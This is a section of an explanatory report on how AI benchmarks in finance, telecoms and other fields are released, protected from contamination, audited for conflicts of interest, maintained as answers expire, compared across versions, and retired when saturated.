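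## Open release, leaked questions and upkeep

Benchmark builders decide separately whether to release the results (the shares of right, wrong and declined answers), the method, the questions, the answers and the scoring code, and many benchmarks described as open release only some of these. Outsiders can check and reuse whatever the builders publish, but AI developers can also train on it, deliberately or not.

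### What to publish and what to keep back

If a benchmark's builder publishes how the questions were chosen, written and checked, another industry can copy the method. But a developer can also use it to mass-produce practice questions for a model. SALUTE, a defence benchmark, did this to train its own model.

A power company can't tell whether a test resembles its work unless it can see the questions. But once the questions are public, keeping the answers secret protects the test only partly, because a developer can pay specialists to answer the questions and train on the results. A common compromise is to publish a sample, as OpenAI did with 220 of GDPval's 1,320 tasks.

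The best argument for publishing a benchmark's answers is that outsiders find mistakes in them. The Agentic Analyst could expose the faulty answer keys in FrontierFinance only because Samaya had released them. A secret test with equally bad keys would keep its reputation. But models can be trained on published answers, and a model with web search might find them during the test. The builder can instead keep the answers private, have a few outside reviewers check them under a confidentiality agreement, and publish the error rate they find.

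Benchmarks need to publish their scoring code because scores can depend on how the test is run. In a comment on an October article about GSMA's telecom benchmarks (GSMA, 2025), a reader wrote that models run locally on TeleMath, a set of 500 calculation problems, scored noticeably lower than the published figures. The team replied that it uses both single attempts and a majority vote over 16 attempts. The difference between these methods could explain such a gap. However, publishing the code also makes it possible for developers to train models to score well with a particular judge, for instance by writing longer answers.

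Publishing results with their margins of error does no harm. The *Open Telco Leaderboard Dataset*, GSMA's results file, lists the standard error and the number of questions beside every score. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b, for example, scored 38% on 100 network faults with a standard error of 4.9 points, so its true accuracy could plausibly be as low as 29% or as high as 47%. Publishing results for each question is riskier when the test is hidden. If a leaderboard shows which four-option questions a submission got right, someone can submit "A" for everything, then "B", then "C", and work out the whole answer key.

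### How test questions reach training data

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies, in a model's training data. It can happen by accident because models train on text collected from the web. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) traces contaminated items to four causes: the benchmark's builders took questions from the internet, other quizzes copied the benchmark's questions, blogs or papers quoted an item as an example (as happened to GPQA), or a question coincided with text already online. In most of the contaminated items, both the question and the answer appeared word for word.

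A search for exact copies of test questions misses paraphrases and translations. Contamination can also come from question-and-answer collections made for training, which may resemble test items, and from developers who add test items to the training data on purpose to climb a leaderboard, according to *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026).

Training on leaked questions can raise benchmark scores substantially. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compared two copies of a small model, one trained on 15,000 ordinary examples and the other on 10,000 such examples plus three copies of the questions from six benchmarks. The clean copy averaged 42.5% on those benchmarks, and the contaminated copy averaged 53.3%. On two of the six, the contaminated copy also beat a version trained on 1.2 million clean examples. This exposure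 was deliberate and concentrated, so a question that appears once among billions of web pages probably has a smaller effect.

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that easy questions leak more than hard ones, because specialists write the hard ones in controlled settings and share them less widely. If so, most of the useful information left in a leaked benchmark would come from a few hard questions. That tendency is plausible, but GPQA's questions are hard and at least one leaked as soon as somebody quoted it. Specialist tests are also at risk of contamination when builders assemble them from exam preparation material. The finance questions in *FINESSE-Bench* (2026) came from public internet sources and training exercises. Its developers didn't fully record each question's source and say they can't rule out contamination.

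In some fields, models can learn the answers from their training data even if the test questions stay private. *Profit Mirage* (2025) tested models on 2,000 questions about financial markets from January 2022 to June 2023. On average, they correctly answered 85% of the questions about share prices and 93% of those about how a share reacted to an event. A test of an AI trading system on that period would partly measure whether the model has memorized what happened.

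Whether this counts as cheating depends on what the test is for. A drilling exam can fairly give credit for remembering the density of fresh water, but a test of reading annual reports shouldn't give credit for remembering a company's revenue. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (Spörer, 2026) uses a benchmark of 2,967 questions about annual reports that Spörer kept off the web until its formal release. This protected the questions and answers, but the companies had already published the reports, mostly for 2021 to 2023, so a model could still know some of the figures.

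### Detecting contamination

Outsiders usually can't search a commercial model's training data, so they look for signs in its behaviour that it has seen the test questions. One method is to hide a wrong option in a multiple-choice question and ask the model to supply it, which a model that has never seen the question should rarely manage. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 all guessed hidden options much less often on newly generated questions than on existing benchmarks.

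The method works poorly for some specialist questions. The wrong options in the question about the slanted well are based on likely mistakes, so a model that understands drilling could work them out without having seen the question. Arbitrary wrong options make leaks easier to detect, but the builder learns less from them about a model's mistakes.

Dates can also help detect contamination. *EDINET-Bench* (2025), which tests models on Japanese financial statements, compares fraud detection scores by fiscal year. If the models had memorised the older reports, they should have scored higher on them, but they did not. The developers took this as a sign that contamination was limited, but added that only reports published after a model's training ended would rule it out. *RPC-Bench* (2026), which tests understanding of research papers, compares newer models with older ones. The newer models could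 have seen more of the papers in training, but they did not consistently score higher. This is weaker evidence of limited contamination, because a newer model can benefit from leaked text and still be worse at the task for other reasons.

If testers can see the probabilities a model assigns to text, they can measure how predictable each question is to the model. Memorised questions should be more predictable and get higher scores. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) applies this test to questions about real-world statistics and reports no positive correlation between unpredictability and score. But memorisation would produce a negative correlation, so this result doesn't show whether models had memorised the questions.

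A review of 55 studies, cited in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), concluded that no existing method works consistently across kinds of contamination, levels of access to the model and stages of training.

Builders can do better by keeping a held-out set of unpublished questions. They then compare each model's scores on the public and hidden questions, including at least one model whose training ended before the release. Here is an invented example:

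| | Public questions | Hidden questions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained before release | 60% | 58% | 2 points |
| Model trained after release | 90% | 78% | 12 points |

The older model can't have seen either set, so its 2-point gap suggests that the public questions are slightly easier. The other 10 points of the newer model's gap are probably due to contamination. If there are only 150 questions in each set, the margin of error on those 10 points is up to about 14 points, so the result could be chance. With 1,500 in each set, it is about 4 points.

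### Four ways to release a benchmark

FinanceBench, Finance Agent, GSMA's telecom benchmarks and FrontierFinance differ in how they split their questions between a public set and a private reserve. The scores below come from different tests, so they can't be compared.

| Benchmark | Public | Kept back | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinanceBench | 150 questions | 10,081 questions | 98.7% (May 2026) |
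| Finance Agent, version 2 | 27 questions | 450 licensed, 450 never released | 65.40% (October 2026) |
| GSMA, version 2.0 | Most of five test sets | Nothing on principle | 65.55 on average (October 2025) |
| FrontierFinance | 220 questions | About 4,300 questions | 56.0% (August 2026) |

Finance Agent has since moved to version 2.1. Vals AI's *Finance Agent Leaderboard and Methodology* listed a best score of 69.47% on that version as of 19 November 2026.

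FinanceBench contains questions about the filings of American public companies, with the documents available. Islam, Kannappan and colleagues describe three kinds of question in *FINANCEBENCH*. A program generated 7,983 from financial statements, annotators wrote 1,323 for particular companies, and another 925 come from asking 25 standard questions about each of 37 companies. The public sample has 50 of each kind. In 2023, the team tested 16 combinations of model and set-up on this sample and checked all 2,400 answers by hand. GPT-4 Turbo with document search answered wrongly or refused to answer 81% of the time.

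Scores have risen since that result. Wizwand, a site that collects published results, lists a system from Vectify AI at 98.7%, or 148 of 150 questions, in its table *Question Answering on FinanceBench N=150*. Better models and better document search could explain the rise, but so could contamination, because the questions have been online since November 2023.

The unpublished questions could help to separate these explanations. Program-generated questions make up 78% of the full set but only a third of the public sample, so a fair comparison needs 50 hidden questions of each kind. The public sample also contains all 25 standard questions, and the hidden versions differ only in company and year, so training a model on the public sample could also raise its score on those hidden questions.

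### A hidden test with practice questions for sale

Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, built Finance Agent to test the work of a junior analyst, such as finding and combining figures from company filings. *Finance Agent Benchmark* (Bigeard, Krishnan and Wu, 2025) describes the original 537 questions, of which 50 were published, 150 were available to researchers on request and 337 were kept private to prevent contamination. The newer split in the table above comes from Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* page, which says that the leaderboard scores use only the 450 questions that are never released.

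Secrecy protects this test much better than partial release protects FinanceBench, and others can reproduce the set-up with an open version of the software that runs the models. But outsiders have to trust Vals AI about the quality of the hidden answers. Vals AI also has to send the questions, though not the answers, to the provider of every hosted model it tests.

The licensed questions create a subtler problem, because practice on them is likely to raise scores on the hidden ones too. Vals AI matched the two sets in category and difficulty, and its *Finance Agent v1.1* page reports that scores on them correlate strongly. That is a sign of a good split, but it is also why the practice is likely to carry over. For its tax benchmark, Vals AI advertised 300 licensed questions for buyers "to evaluate and improve models". Vals AI could check for training on the licensed questions by publishing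 both scores for each model, since a model trained on them should do unusually well on them compared with the hidden ones.

### Tests that an industry shares

GSMA publishes its benchmarks so that any operator or developer can run them. Version 1.0, introduced in February 2025, had only four test sets, and two of them covered mathematics and formal logic unrelated to telecoms (GSMA, 2025). For version 2.0, twelve operators submitted 34 use cases for AI, most of which concerned managing, configuring or troubleshooting networks. GSMA replaced the two general sets with TeleMath, TeleLogs (finding the cause of a network fault) and TeleYAML (turning an engineer's request into a configuration file).

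This arrangement draws on the needs of people who will use the models. Operators can take part without exposing their networks because their submissions are combined and anonymised, according to GSMA's *Addressing the AI Accuracy Gap*. But the arrangement has the weakest protection against contamination, since anyone can train on the questions.

The top models scored under 30 on TeleYAML, which GSMA took as proof that they can't yet automate networks. GPT-5 got 27.07 and Grok-4-fast 26.67, and most other models were between 25 and 30. GSMA attributes the narrow range to the files' rigid format, which gives larger models little advantage. The scoring may be partly responsible, since a single language model marks every file from 1 to 10 and might give most of them similar marks. Outsiders would need that model's instructions and the dataset to check this, and readers have asked for both. The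 models tested are from 2025, and GSMA has since added new operator tasks in a third release, according to Middle East AI News' *Open Telco AI Leaderboard Release 3 launched at MWC Barcelona* in March 2026.

### A vendor at the top of its own ranking

Samaya sells an AI system for investment research. Zhang, Koyluoglu and colleagues (2026), in *FrontierFinance*, report that this system scored 56.0% on the company's benchmark, ahead of Claude Fable 5 at 49.2%. Samaya AI (2026) put that lead in the headline of its press release. (An unrelated test of long financial tasks on a computer, also called *FrontierFinance* (2026), appeared in April.)

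The comparison is between whole systems, each made up of a model and a harness, the software that gives the model tools and runs its searches. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 33.0% with web search alone and 45.0% in the open Finance Agent harness, so a change of harness can make a bigger difference than Samaya's 6.8-point lead. The comparison is fair for someone buying a finished product, but it doesn't show that Samaya has a better model.

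Two of Samaya's decisions may have favoured its own system. It released 220 questions from a pool of more than 4,500 and kept the rest for internal development and future releases. Developers who work with thousands of questions by the same experts, marked in the same way, learn what those experts look for. Samaya also limited every system to 300 seconds and 200 tool calls per question, and it built its own system for speed. Claude Fable 5 averaged under three minutes per question on Samaya's benchmark, compared with about ten minutes in the same open harness at Vals AI, which allows two hours. The questions differ, so the limit may not have hurt Claude Fable 5.

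Samaya published the questions, answers and grading code, and disclosed the reserve of 4,300 and the limits. A vendor that hid these would be harder to criticise. The competitor that audited Samaya's answer keys also had an interest in finding faults.

### What disclosure can fix

Conflicts of interest affect the other arrangements too. AT&T co-led the group that designed TeleLogs, and its small model, tuned from Google's Gemma, ranked first on the test, ahead of GPT-5. TeleLogs has more than 2,000 practice questions and 800 test questions of the same kind, so a model trained on the practice questions could do well without being good at diagnosing real faults. A reader asked for the model's scores on both parts, and GSMA referred them to the paper that introduced the dataset.

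Vals AI sells practice questions to companies whose models it might rank. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in Vals AI, argues in *Investing in Vals* that public datasets leak and saturate. That is true, and it also helps sell private tests. In Spörer's study, Claude Opus 4.6 graded most of the models and also came first. These possible conflicts of interest don't prove that any ranking is wrong.

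Disclosure helps when it gives readers information they can act on, such as who paid for the benchmark, which developers saw which questions and when, and how many versions of each system the builder tried. The number of versions matters because a builder who reports only the best of many benefits from luck. If ten versions are equally good and each score has a standard error of 2 points, the highest score will be about 3 points too high on average.

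Even with disclosure, readers can't tell how much of Samaya's 6.8-point lead comes from familiarity with its own questions. An outsider could find out by running Samaya's system on questions it had no part in writing, such as Vals AI's hidden set. Until then, readers should treat the lead as a vendor's estimate. Vendors could also leave their own products out of the ranking, or list them separately, and let someone else run the test.

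### Answers that expire

The outdated rheumatic fever rule in AusClinBench rewarded models that repeated old guidance. This will happen to any benchmark about laws, standards or prices if nobody maintains it. If a share $h$ of the answers becomes wrong every year, the share still correct after $t$ years is

$$(1-h)^t$$

If 5% of a benchmark's correct answers go out of date each year, about 19% of its answers are wrong after four years. A model that knows every current rule would then score about 81%, and a model that knows only the old rules could outscore it.

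Zhang and colleagues at Samaya describe three ways to handle answers that change over time. Builders can ask only about things that don't change, which excludes much of a specialist's work. They can freeze the documents, which keeps the test stable but makes the collection smaller and less realistic than the open web. Or they can date every question and tell the model to answer as of that date, as Samaya does. The company also leaves out questions that ask for forecasts, because later documents on the web would reveal the outcome.

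A question that specifies a date keeps the same correct answer, but what it measures gradually changes. A future model will have trained on documents from after that date and may know the answer without searching for it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest rewriting the questions with newer dates from time to time. A question about an engineering standard can name the edition, such as "under the 2019 edition", so that its answer stays correct. After the next revision, however, it tests knowledge of the old rules, and a company that wants to know whether a model follows the current ones needs a new question.

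Vague dates cause trouble much sooner. The original Finance Agent required models to answer as if the date were 7 April 2025, but many of its questions used phrases like "current year" or "last three quarters". In early 2026, Vals AI replaced many of these phrases with exact periods, had finance experts check the data again, and reran every model.

A maintainer should record the source, edition and date of each answer, and check the source again when a new edition appears. If a rule changes, retiring the question and writing a new one with its own number is better than silently editing the old key, because earlier scores were based on that key. Language models used as judges need the same care. In November 2025, Vals AI had to replace the model that graded its tax test because the provider had withdrawn it.

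### A better model or an easier test?

Repairing a benchmark makes new scores hard to compare with old ones, because a difference can come from a change in the model or in the test. Terminal-Bench (2026), a benchmark of command-line tasks, repaired 28 of its 89 tasks and ran the same systems on both versions. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 had the largest gain, improving by 12.1%. Since the system was the same both times, the gain came from the repairs, apart from any effect of chance.

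Finance Agent's published scores allow the same comparison, because several models took more than one version.

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 64.37% | 51.51% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | – | 65.40% | 67.66% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | – | – | 69.47% |

Each of these models had the top score on one version. The 1-point rise in the best score from version 1.1 in May to version 2 in October understates the models' progress, because version 2 was much harder. On version 2, Gemini 4 Argon beat Claude Opus 4.7 by 14 points. The best score rose by another 4 points from October to November, but more than half of that rise came from the change in the test, since Gemini 4 Argon itself gained 2.3 points between the two versions.

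This calculation depends on which model links the versions. Of the 38 highest-ranked models on version 2.1, 24 had also taken version 2. These 24 scored 6.9 points higher on version 2.1 on average, but the changes ranged from a loss of 0.7 to a gain of 12.0, so no single correction can convert an old score into a new one. The average is probably a little high, because the 38 exclude models that did badly on version 2.1.

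Old models often disappear, and then nobody can rerun them. A builder can prepare for this by carrying some questions over unchanged. Suppose each version has 400 questions, 200 of which are in both. An older model took version 1 and a newer one took version 2:

| | Only in version 1 | In both | Only in version 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 75% | 55% | – | 65% |
| Newer model | – | 67% | 47% | 57% |

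The total fell by 8 points, so the newer model looks worse. On the shared questions it is 12 points better. If its advantage is the same on the other questions, the change in the total is

$$-8 = 12 - 20$$

where 12 is the improvement in the model and −20 the effect of a harder test. With 200 shared questions, the margin of error on the 12 is at most about 10 points, so the newer model is very probably better but the size of its lead is uncertain.

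The questions shared between versions have been in use longest. If they have leaked, they will overstate the newer model's gain, so it is safest to choose them from the hidden set. Their wording, answers and scoring must also stay the same. Spörer revised all six question wordings in his annual report benchmark, corrected 82 answers and tightened the judge's instructions, but he still compares the new scores with a human baseline of 82.8% from the earlier version. The three models that beat this baseline may have done so partly because the test changed.

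Scores from GSMA's two versions show the effect. GPT-4 averaged 56.96 on version 1.0 and GPT-5 averaged 65.55 on version 2.0, a rise of 8.6 points. Two test sets were in both versions, and GPT-5 scored higher on each, by 7.6 points on TeleQnA and by 29 points on a set that tests whether models can identify which working group a standards document belongs to. If GSMA used the same questions both times, the averages hide most of the progress, because version 2.0 added TeleYAML, on which nearly every model scores poorly.

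### Saturation and retirement

A benchmark is saturated when it no longer tells the best models apart, and this can happen well below 100%. On Vals AI's retired tax test, GPT-4o from November 2024 got 74.53% and GPT-5.6 Sol, from 2026, got 74.78%. With 1,223 hidden questions, the test has a margin of error of about 2.4 points, so it showed no difference between models well over a year apart. Wrong answer keys, outdated tax rules or questions that are hard for every model could hold all scores down in this way.

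Finance Agent may be approaching the same point. On version 2.1, the top eight models are within 2.4 points of each other. If this version also has 450 hidden questions, the margin of error on each score could be as large as 4 points. The sixth-ranked model, Inkling 2 Small, costs $0.18 per question and the leader costs $4.83, so a buyer could reasonably choose on price.

When a test stops being useful, the builder should say so, give the date and reason, and keep the old results available, as Vals AI does on its archived pages. Retired questions no longer need protection, so the builder can then release the hidden ones for outsiders to audit, except any that the next version reuses. FinanceBench has had no such clear ending. Patronus AI, its maker, says on its *FinanceBench* page that the company's evaluation platform is retired but the dataset remains available. The 2023 public release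 hasn't changed since November 2024, and developers still report new scores on it.

A saturated test can still serve as a minimum requirement. Islam and colleagues meant FinanceBench's questions to be straightforward, so that failing them would show a model to be unfit for financial work. A bank could keep using the test that way, but it should write new questions of the same kind from this year's filings, because a model may have memorised the 150 public ones.
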